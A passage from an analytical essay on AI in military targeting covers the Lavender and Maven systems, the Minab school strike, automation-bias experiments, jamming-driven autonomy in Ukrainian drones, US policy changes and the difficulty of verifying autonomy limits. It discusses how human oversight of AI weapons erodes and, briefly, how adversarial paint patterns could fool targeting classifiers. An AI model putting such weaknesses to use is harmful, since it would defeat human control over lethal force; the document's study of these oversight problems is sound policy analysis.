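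Some of this is hard to reconcile with other evidence. +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides from a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. The lecturer also stressed that people make the final decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal comparison of the two accounts, notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

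The officers' account remains unconfirmed, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully assess it without access to the systems. But the two accounts of approval conflict less than they seem to, because the IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. Both could be accurate if the army required an independent examination and busy officers treated 20 seconds as enough.

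### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States used AI on a similar scale in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Its main system was Maven, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir. IANS, again citing the Washington Post, reports that the military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that the military struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in that time.

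One American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, the company's model Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

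These explanations could all be true, but they suggest different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful officer could have studied the file for half an hour and still approved the strike, because the file was wrong. A recent photograph would have helped more than extra time. If someone did give a warning, human review worked up to that point, but nobody with authority acted on the warning. If officers relied too heavily on the software, they needed more time or a stronger reason to question it. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, it is unclear which of these failures mattered most at Minab, or whether AI caused any of them.

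### The number of reviewers needed

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but several people can work at once, so each review can take longer than that. The table assumes that targets arrive evenly, that one person reviews each target and that nobody takes a break.

| Time per target | Total work for 1,000 targets | Reviewers on duty at any time | People needed on eight-hour shifts |
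|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 7 | 21 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 21 | 63 |

If two people had to review every target separately for 30 minutes, the military would need 126 people. That is a small number for the US armed forces, so a staff shortage would be a poor excuse for a 20-second check. The actual review time may also have been much longer than 86 seconds, because planners can examine many targets before a war starts.

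Adding reviewers does not help if one commander has to approve every strike personally. Even without sleeping, the commander would have only 86 seconds for each decision and would have to rely almost entirely on subordinates and software. Reviewers also need information, so giving them thirty minutes is useful only if they can order a new photograph, call someone who knows the area or read the original reports.

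The same calculation for Lavender suggests that the Israeli army could have chosen to spend longer on each target. Reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at 30 minutes each. A hundred analysts on eight-hour shifts could finish the longer review in a little over three weeks. Investigating a person properly may take far longer than 30 minutes. Still, an officer who defended the program told +972 Magazine that it was not worth investing "manpower and time" in a junior militant, which is a judgment about priorities that a different army might not have shared.

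### Experiments on automation bias

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for automation bias with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and was usually right, while others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to announce problems, participants using it noticed 59% of them, while those without it noticed 97%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction to act, about 65% of its users followed it even though the instruments showed it was wrong.

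*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz (a former Pentagon official) and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest experiment in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants gave an answer, and some then saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, and those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it. Over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the described competence of the adviser also affected the results.

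This complicates a claim that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) made to the GGE in its *General statement* (2024), that people clearly defer more to machines as the machines become more autonomous. The centre also warned of "nominal human control". The danger is real, but it seems to vary with the person and the task. A short course that teaches officers what the software can do might even make them trust it too much. Horowitz and Kahn tested the general public on a task with no lives at stake, though, so trained officers may behave differently.

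Incorrect AI advice can mislead experts too. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Half received correct advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. The study was small and involved no real patients, but it suggests that a warning and a short course do not remove the problem.

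Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first of three experiments, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong. Time pressure, or payment for correct answers with immediate feedback, changed overall accuracy, but people still did better when the assistant was right and worse when it was wrong.

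These figures also show why people rely on such systems. If the two effects stayed the same whatever the assistant's overall accuracy, using one that was right 90% of the time would raise users' average accuracy by 21 points (0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 15). Users would still do worse on the puzzles it got wrong than if they had worked alone. Automation bias is therefore hard for an organisation to notice, because decisions can still improve on average.

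### Whether better review is possible

Defenders of AI targeting reply that humans make terrible mistakes without AI. They can cite the *Vincennes*, and B. made the same argument about Gaza, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. They are right to compare AI with real officers, who are tired, grieving and sometimes vengeful, and good software might well make fewer errors per target.

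But software also changes the number of targets. According to +972 Magazine, the Israeli army's lists of people to kill in their homes once contained only a few dozen senior operatives, and officers investigated each one at length. If those officers were wrong 20% of the time, a list of 50 people would contain 10 mistakes. A program with half their error rate would make 3,700 mistakes on a list of 37,000. RUSI's judgement that Israel's use of AI was more about speed than accuracy suggests that the total number of mistakes is the relevant comparison.

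Defenders also argue that militaries can restore real review through better training, better interfaces and a slower pace. Some evidence supports this. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested interfaces that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by asking them to give their own answer first. These interfaces reduced over-reliance more than explaining the suggestion did, although people liked the most effective designs least.

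An army could use the same idea by hiding the program's score until an analyst had reached a conclusion from the original intelligence. It could also measure how often its reviewers catch errors. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A targeting centre could similarly insert 50 files it knew to be wrong, with safeguards to keep anyone from acting on them. If reviewers rejected 45, the army would estimate *d* at 90%. If they rejected only 5, the estimate would be 10%, and the army would know that its approval step was catching few errors.

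A slower pace is the simplest remedy but probably the hardest to maintain, since commanders have strong reasons to speed up during a war. Some weapons, such as ships' defensive guns, must fire immediately, so their use has to be restricted in other ways. When the targets are people asleep in their homes, the time pressure comes mostly from the army's own plans.

### When approval only assigns blame

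Approval is most useful when the reviewer knows something the software does not. The C-RAM gun meets this condition because its operator and its software guard against different mistakes. Reviewers also need enough time to use what they know, and they must be able to refuse without being punished. B. said his superiors shouted at officers to bring them more targets. Under that pressure, an officer who rejected half the list would have looked like an obstacle, even with good reasons.

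The law holds people responsible, so an officer who approves a strike may have to answer for it even if these conditions were not met and the officer had no realistic chance of finding the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the human operator may absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Accountability can make reviewers more careful, as the experiment from 2000 suggests, but only if they have the means to do better.

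More accurate software could make this problem worse. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 targets a day. At a 10% error rate, the reviewer gets about five wrong targets a day and has good reason to stay alert. At 0.1%, the reviewer gets about one every 20 working days, and after weeks of correct answers it would be natural to stop looking closely. The total harm could still fall, but not if the army approved a hundred times as many targets and its reviewers had lost the habit of rejecting them. To bound the harm, the army would also have to limit how many targets it approves.

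## Do autonomy limits hold under operational pressure?

A cap on the number of approved targets limits harm only while commanders keep to it, and in a war they have reasons not to. Every autonomy limit has drawbacks in combat, such as letting a target escape, causing a drone to miss, or requiring a pilot to stay within range of enemy artillery. Armies hardly notice these drawbacks in peacetime, so a limit that has lasted through twenty years of peace could still fail in the first month of fighting.

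At least six pressures can weaken a limit, and each should leave different evidence behind.

| Pressure | How it weakens a limit | What would show it at work |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | The operator cannot reach the weapon, so engineers let it continue alone | Autonomous functions spread fastest where jamming is heaviest, and more slowly where crews have a link that resists it |
| Attacks faster than human reaction | Nobody has time to approve each shot | Defenders drop approval against fast or massed attacks but keep it against slow ones |
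| Shortage of operators | Each person supervises more weapons and gives each one less attention | The number of weapons per operator rises |
| Fear that the enemy has no such limit | Commanders expect to lose if they keep theirs | Officials cite enemy weapons when they relax a rule |
| Exceptions and waivers | The rule survives but covers fewer weapons | Waivers become more common, or officials keep renewing temporary ones |
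| Redefinition of terms | Officials keep the wording and change what it covers | Practice changes while official statements stay the same |

The Russia-Ukraine war is the best test of the first four, because both armies use huge numbers of drones and jam each other's. The United States is a better place to look for waivers and redefinition, since its rules are unusually explicit.

### How jamming led to terminal guidance

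Most of Ukraine's small strike drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. Originally the pilot had to steer until impact. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from a Washington think tank, explains why this often failed. Russian troops put portable jammers around valuable equipment, which drowned out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres, so pilots lost control in the last few seconds. Hills and buildings could also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes interfered with its drones.

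Engineers responded to jamming in several steps. One early fix was a kind of cruise control, in which the drone makes no decisions of its own. When the signal weakens, the pilot can tell a drone fitted with the VGI-9 targeting system to hold its height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area.

The next step was *terminal guidance*. The pilot locks on to a target in the video, and a small onboard computer then tracks that part of the picture and steers the drone into the target. CSIS puts the average locking distance in combat at about 1 km, well outside the range of a portable jammer, so the drone can finish the attack after losing its link to the pilot.

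Terminal guidance also moves the last human decision earlier. At 100 km/h, a drone takes 36 seconds to fly 1 km. If the link has gone and an ambulance stops beside the target during that time, the pilot cannot call off the attack.

Engineers then added software that finds targets for the pilot. ZIR, a Ukrainian company, makes a module about the size of a bar of soap that can recognise soldiers, trucks, tanks and civilian cars. Other software lets a drone reach an area without GPS by comparing successive camera images.

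Together these functions nearly make an autonomous weapon. According to CSIS, ZIR wants a drone that can fly, find targets and attack them independently, and its system can already accept a mission to search a specified zone without communications. Each step solved a practical problem for pilots, and until the last step no one had to decide whether a machine should choose whom to attack.

### How many drones have it, and how well it works

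In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it acquired that year. CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have such guidance, Breaking Defense reported in March 2025. That goal would have meant about a million drones. A firmer figure is the 33,000 AI guidance kits that the software company Auterion planned to send Ukraine by the end of 2025 under a $50 million Pentagon contract, or about $1,500 per kit, according to Euromaidan Press, citing the *FT*.

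Guidance then spread to larger drones. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that short-range FPV drones began getting AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range strike drones did in 2026. The Singapore research institute RSIS (2026) reports that analysts counted 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026 by such longer-range drones, which can fly 30 to 200 km.

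CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs an average of 6.7 drones per hit without autonomous navigation and 1.3 with it. CSIS's interviewees gave similar figures of eight or nine drones per target without it and one or two with it.

These figures probably overstate how well the technology works. Many of the people CSIS interviewed make or use it, and they counted a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target as a success. Defense One (2026) reports that a popular module, the TFL-1, makes a hit four times as likely, but that claim comes from its manufacturer. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with vehicles moving over rough ground. Even so, a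 module that only doubled the hit rate would halve the number of drones a unit needs, which is a strong reason to buy it.

Ukraine has also automated part of its drone buying. Since March 2026 its Defence Ministry has used combat data to rank drones by performance, and the General Staff uses the ranking to decide what to order, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026). If drones with more autonomy hit more targets, this system will direct more money to them, even if nobody debates autonomy itself.

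### What people still decide

The pilot of a drone with terminal guidance still finds and identifies the target and decides to attack. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes AI in Ukraine's weapons as still mainly human-in-the-loop. According to Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, the TFL-1 can operate alone if its link fails, but only after a human has chosen the target. Under the Pentagon's definitions, such drones are semi-autonomous.

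Automation has gone further in defence against drones. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shahed-type drones, and the jet-powered version flies at 500 to 600 km/h. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) describes a Ukrainian interceptor that automates 95% of the engagement. The operator clicks once on a target on a screen, and the interceptor flies to it, recognises it and destroys it. Varenikova (2026), in a New York Times report, counted dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since the previous November. She writes that with more autonomy, interceptors could launch automatically as soon as radar detects an attack.

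Speed is a plausible but so far not compelling reason to remove that last click. A drone flying at 600 km/h covers 10 km in a minute, so if radar detects it 30 km away, the defenders have three minutes. That is enough time to click on one drone but perhaps not on fifty. Removing the click would also be less dangerous here than elsewhere, because the target has no crew. The main risk would be to friendly aircraft, as it was with the Patriot batteries in 2003.

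There is one report of Ukrainian drones killing people without a human choosing the targets. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that in 2024 ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut in what he called "Terminator mode", cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked whatever they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Human-piloted drones later found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

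Kokhanovskyy works in the industry and might benefit from the publicity, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes the test as a one-off. If the account is true, someone had the capability by mid-2024 and broke the limit by using it against people, but the practice did not visibly spread in the following two years.

Ukraine's official position is also hard to interpret. Gerald Mako writes in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI during the final stage of interception. Taken literally, this would ban terminal guidance, which Ukraine buys in enormous quantities. The rule may apply only to choosing targets, or units may be ignoring it. CSIS found that Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon, so it would be hard to say exactly when a unit had used one.

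### Operators, cables and fear of the enemy

Drone pilots are scarce and in danger. RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* reports that Russia formed a unit called Rubicon to hunt them. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said in July 2025 that he wanted operators to control drones from any city in the country, with autonomy as the next stage. CSIS says soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

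A shortage of pilots explains why Ukraine automates flying, but it is a weaker reason to automate the decision to attack. The Kyiv Independent, citing ministry figures, reports that Ukrainian drones made 200,218 successful strikes in June 2026, up from 105,800 in January. The June total is about 6,700 a day. If each success took five attempts and a person spent one minute deciding on each attempt, the decisions would take about 560 hours a day, or 70 people on eight-hour shifts. Many more people would be needed in practice, because someone has to be watching when a target appears, but deciding to attack takes a pilot much less time than flying the drone.

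Crews can also get around jamming without autonomy. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn mention drones that receive their pilot's commands through a thin fibre-optic cable, which unwinds as they fly. The pilot from the 110th Brigade expected these drones to become more common. Cables limit range and can snag, but their use shows that jamming directly threatens the radio link and only indirectly the human role. If Ukraine kept buying autonomy for missions that cables could handle as well, jamming would be a poor explanation for those purchases.

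Fear of the enemy is harder to measure. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency claimed that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets on its own. The same month, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) judged that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. Both could be right if the V2U had the function but it worked badly. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes Russia's investment in the technology. A rival's capability can create pressure well before it works reliably, because a military that waits for proof may first see the capability work in combat.

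Senior Ukrainian officials expect the human role to shrink. According to Euromaidan Press' *A surprise for the enemy* (2026), Kyrylo Budanov, who heads the president's office, said in April 2026 that just adding drones no longer fundamentally changes the battlefield. He said autonomy would define the next phase. In Ukrinform's *Battlefield future depends on full system integration and decision automation*, the armed forces' deputy commander-in-chief says future interceptors will need only a target's coordinates. But he also expects automated decision-making to help humans decide quickly, so they would keep some role.

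### Rewriting the Pentagon's directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and keeps commanders accountable for how they use them.

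The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS, so outsiders cannot tell what will change. The delay could mean that officials are arguing over the safeguards, or just that 90 days was too short.

A revision could weaken the limit without changing its best-known phrase, the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". If the Pentagon allowed "every vehicle in this valley" to count as a specific group of targets, many more weapons would qualify as semi-autonomous and could skip senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. An update could also close loopholes, so its effect would depend on the details.

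Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Western reporting, describes a revised American doctrine on choosing military targets. Under current rules, humans initiate actions. The doctrine reportedly foresees a possible move to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control, and says that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress may require fully autonomous systems. If the summary is accurate, the Pentagon has not yet relaxed its rule but is citing speed and competition as reasons it might.

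Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the rush in a letter, warning that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into harming civilians in an allied country so that the ally would restrict American access to its bases. This risk gives commanders a selfish reason to care about civilians, at least in countries that host American forces.

Congress may make some of the limits harder to remove. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to put the directive's review process into law. Its draft would also require a way to stop each system, records of how the system selected targets, and a central register of failures and near misses. If the draft becomes law, the Pentagon will not be able to drop the reviews by rewriting its own policy. But the committee also urged the military to "maximize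 uses" of the technology, and the Pentagon had proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would do the testing. If nobody has the staff to carry out the reviews properly, they might stop very little even if the law requires them.

### Autonomous Warfare Command and faster procurement

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. Hegseth said Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt, and he wants to move decisions and money closer to frontline units.

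*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a later memo that set the timetable. The Pentagon plans to propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

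The command does not change any autonomy limit by itself. Much of its work will probably involve remotely piloted drones, since the Pentagon uses "autonomous" loosely. But its leaders will have a strong interest in fielding weapons quickly, and it is unclear whether anyone of equal rank will have as much interest in slowing them down.

Other changes push the same way. In July Hegseth put a single manager, who reports directly to senior leaders, in charge of uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In October he issued a directive to speed up defences against drones. A spokesperson for the task force involved said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Trump's memorandum also gave agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures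 to adopt the newest AI models rapidly.

Slow procurement does harm if it leaves soldiers without defences against drones. Faster buying need not weaken the limits, because a purchasing office can cut duplicate paperwork and keep every test. How long testing takes and how often officials use the directive's waiver for urgent military need would be evidence of whether the limits are holding. Congress receives reports of those waivers, so at least its members should notice a rise.

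### Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon

The company that supplies a system can also set limits. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In a February 2026 statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to fully autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that current models were not reliable enough for them. He accepted partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and said that fully autonomous ones might one day be important.

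The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in court under two different laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

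The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the California court ruled on free speech and the appeals court ruled on security. Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

Trump's June memorandum, which covers suppliers more generally, tells agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of a military AI system, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though this requirement can be waived for up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many people see the contract provision as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

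The government has a serious argument. No army wants a supplier that could switch off its software during a battle, and voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. But a contract term is different from an off-switch, because a company could promise never to interfere with a running system and still refuse to sell it for certain purposes.

The dispute also shows that one supplier can achieve little alone. Anthropic kept its limits, but they apply only to Claude, and the Pentagon can buy a model from another company. A supplier's limit would bind the military only if every capable supplier adopted it or the law required it. Penalising the first company to insist on a limit makes others less likely to do the same.

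### Limits that have held

Humans still decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union came closest to changing this. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes how Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system that would retaliate if an attack killed the country's leaders. Although they feared a surprise attack that might give them only minutes to respond, they instead built Perimeter, which left the final step to officers in a deep bunker.

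In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also endorsed this limit, jointly affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one, but it would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban. So even this limit does more to keep humans in control of the final decision than of the analysis behind it. It has also never been tested in a war between nuclear powers in which one side was losing its ability to communicate.

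Commanders sometimes restrict conventional weapons too. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly over the horizon and search for a ship by itself. Paul Scharre explains in *Army of None* (2018) that officers were reluctant to fire it without knowing what it would find, and the navy later withdrew it. However, their reluctance was never tested in a major naval war.

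A restriction imposed after an accident proved less durable, lasting only ten days. Scharre writes that after a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in March 2003, American crews kept their launchers on standby so that the automatic mode could not fire. On 2 April, an F/A-18 appeared on their screens as a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered crews to make the launchers ready. The officer did not mean to authorise a shot, but one battery was still in automatic mode and fired at once.

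### Why some limits last

The cases differ in what the limit cost, and in how many people could lift it.

| Limit | Cost of keeping it | Who could lift it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot steers until impact (Ukraine) | Most drones miss under jamming | Any unit with a guidance module | Gave way on a large scale from 2025 |
| A person chooses the target (Ukraine) | Low if the link lasts until the drone locks on | A unit or manufacturer, through software | Mostly held, with one reported breach |
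| Patriot launchers on standby | A slower response to missiles | An officer on duty | Lifted after ten days |
| Anthropic's terms for Claude | The Pentagon loses some uses of one model | Anthropic, or the Pentagon by changing supplier | Anthropic kept them; the Pentagon penalised it |
| A person decides on nuclear launch | Low, except after an attack on the leadership | A few national leaders | Held |

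Whether operators keep a limit seems to depend mostly on what they lose by keeping it and what they risk by dropping it. Nuclear weapons are so destructive that their owners gain little from launching them slightly faster and could lose everything through a mistake. A Ukrainian pilot who insisted on steering until impact would have wasted most of their drones, while an occasional hit on the wrong target would usually have harmed someone else.

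The cost of a limit can also change during a war. Suppose a drone hits 75% of the time once it has locked on, and *j* is the share of drones that lose their link before the pilot can choose a target. The success rate with a human choosing is then:

**Success rate = (1 − j) × 75%**

If jamming cuts off 10% of drones before the pilot can choose a target, the success rate is 67.5%, and a unit needs about 1.5 drones per hit. Software that chose targets as well as a pilot would need 1.3, so keeping the human decision requires few extra drones. If jamming cuts off 80%, the success rate falls to 15%, about the rate that led Ukraine to adopt terminal guidance, and the unit needs 6.7 drones per hit.

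Current software probably chooses targets less well than a pilot does, particularly when the targets are camouflaged or civilians are nearby, so removing the human would bring a smaller advantage in practice. But if Russia extends its jamming well beyond the distance at which drones lock on, Ukrainian commanders will face the same incentive that ended manual steering. Fibre-optic cables, radio relays and jam-resistant links would keep *j* low, and funding them might do more to preserve the human decision than another written rule.

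## Can anyone check that an autonomy limit is being kept?

An army can partly establish by testing whether its strike drone will stay inside its operating envelope. Testing does much less for a rival government that wants to know whether the army is applying that envelope at all, because the rival would have to trust the army's account of the tests and of any later changes to the software.

### What an army can learn from its own tests

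Some limits are easy for the owner to test. If a timer is meant to end each mission after twenty minutes, engineers can examine the circuit, run it a few hundred times and be fairly sure it works. A cap on engagements is similarly easy to test if a separate device counts them. A limit on target types is much harder to test because it depends on software that classifies what the drone's sensors pick up. The software might recognise thousands of tanks and then mistake a tractor for one.

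Engineers can use statistics to put a bound on how often this happens. Suppose the software has an unknown probability *p* of choosing a wrong target in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures can work out how large *p* could be before such a clean record had only a 5% chance of occurring:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

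The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 trials with no failures, the bound is 1 in 100, and after 3,000 it is 1 in 1,000.

An army would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a weapon's failure rate was below 1 in 10,000, the rate in Scharre's example. At 20 live trials a day, this would take just over four years. If the weapon failed once, the army would need about 47,000 trials in total.

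A simulator could run 30,000 trials overnight, but the results would apply to the real world only as far as the simulator resembles it. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS recommended "realistic simulations", but the army would need live trials to find out whether its simulations were realistic. Thousands of images from a video recorded on one flight count as far fewer independent trials, because they share the same weather and light.

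### Enemies and software updates

The 3/*n* bound also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions in which the army will use the weapon. Combat involves smoke, mud, half-destroyed vehicles and equipment that nobody photographed before the war. Above all, it involves an enemy who looks for the software's mistakes and tries to cause them.

Suppose a pattern of paint makes the software mistake a bus for a missile launcher, and the pattern appears in one ordinary scene in a million. In 30,000 trials, testers would have only a 3% chance of seeing it. An enemy who discovered the pattern could paint it on every bus in a city. The Pentagon requires its testers to try weapons against opponents who adapt, which helps, but testers can only try the tricks they think of.

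A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but failures in testing are still very informative, because a weapon that makes mistakes on a test range will probably make more in a war.

Software updates add to the problem because, strictly speaking, each new version of the targeting software starts again at zero trials. An army that ran 20 live trials a day and updated its drones every month could fit in only about 600 trials between updates, which would support a bound of 1 in 200. In practice, engineers repeat some old tests and argue that the update left most of the software alone. That is hard to argue for a neural network, because retraining it on new images of tanks can also change how it classifies buses.

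The December draft recommended a new review only for changes with "a significant impact" on a weapon's targeting functions or its expected effects. An army would have to judge whether an update was significant before running the tests that could show it.

### Legal reviews

Legal reviews of new weapons provide another check. Additional Protocol I already requires them, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded the GGE. Reviewers consider whether international law would prohibit a weapon in some or all circumstances, so they can help define the limits on its use. They might approve a munition for use against warships on the open sea but not against vehicles in a town.

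A Stockholm institute's briefing, listed on UNODA's page for the 2026 talks, describes procurement as the phase when states conduct these legal reviews and specify how people will interact with a weapon. This timing is useful because the buyer can still refuse to pay until the manufacturer hands over its test data or adds a recording device.

A review is a weak check on the state itself, though. The state's own lawyers carry it out, usually in secret. Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol, told the GGE that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations. The December draft encouraged states to exchange "relevant practices", but only voluntarily and subject to military and commercial secrecy. A rival might therefore learn how another country organises its reviews but not what they found about any particular drone. Even an excellent review cannot show that a commander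 later kept to its conditions.

### What inspectors can count

Treaty inspectors have mostly looked for objects and substances. The table compares four agreements with a limit on a drone's autonomy.

| Agreement | What inspectors examine | What a violator has to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Amounts of nuclear material, and particles on swabs from buildings | Uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce it |
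| New START (US and Russia, signed 2010, now expired) | Warheads on missiles that the inspectors choose | Extra warheads |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared stocks, and samples from chemical plants | Chemicals and their residues |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (now defunct) | Numbers and types of tanks, guns and aircraft | Large vehicles |
| A limit on a drone's autonomy | The software on the day of the visit | A file |

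A limit on a drone's autonomy is harder to verify than a limit on enriched uranium or tanks, because the drone's owner can change its software after the inspectors leave. A factory that has enriched uranium is very hard to clean completely, and a tank division is hard to hide because it needs so much space.

Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, points out that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would avoid this problem. Inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and mounting points under the wings. But he counts around 40 countries that already own armed drones and does not expect those countries to give them up.

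Developing autonomous weapons may be harder to hide than switching them on. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) expected that any militarily powerful system would need so much development and testing under full autonomous control that the work would be difficult to conceal.

That was a reasonable expectation in 2013. Since then, armies have openly developed nearly all the parts for other purposes. A drone that finds a target and then waits for an operator's click gives its makers most of the test data they would need to remove that step. The reported Ukrainian attack near Bakhmut in 2024 involved only ten quadcopters, and outsiders know about it because a drone maker chose to disclose it.

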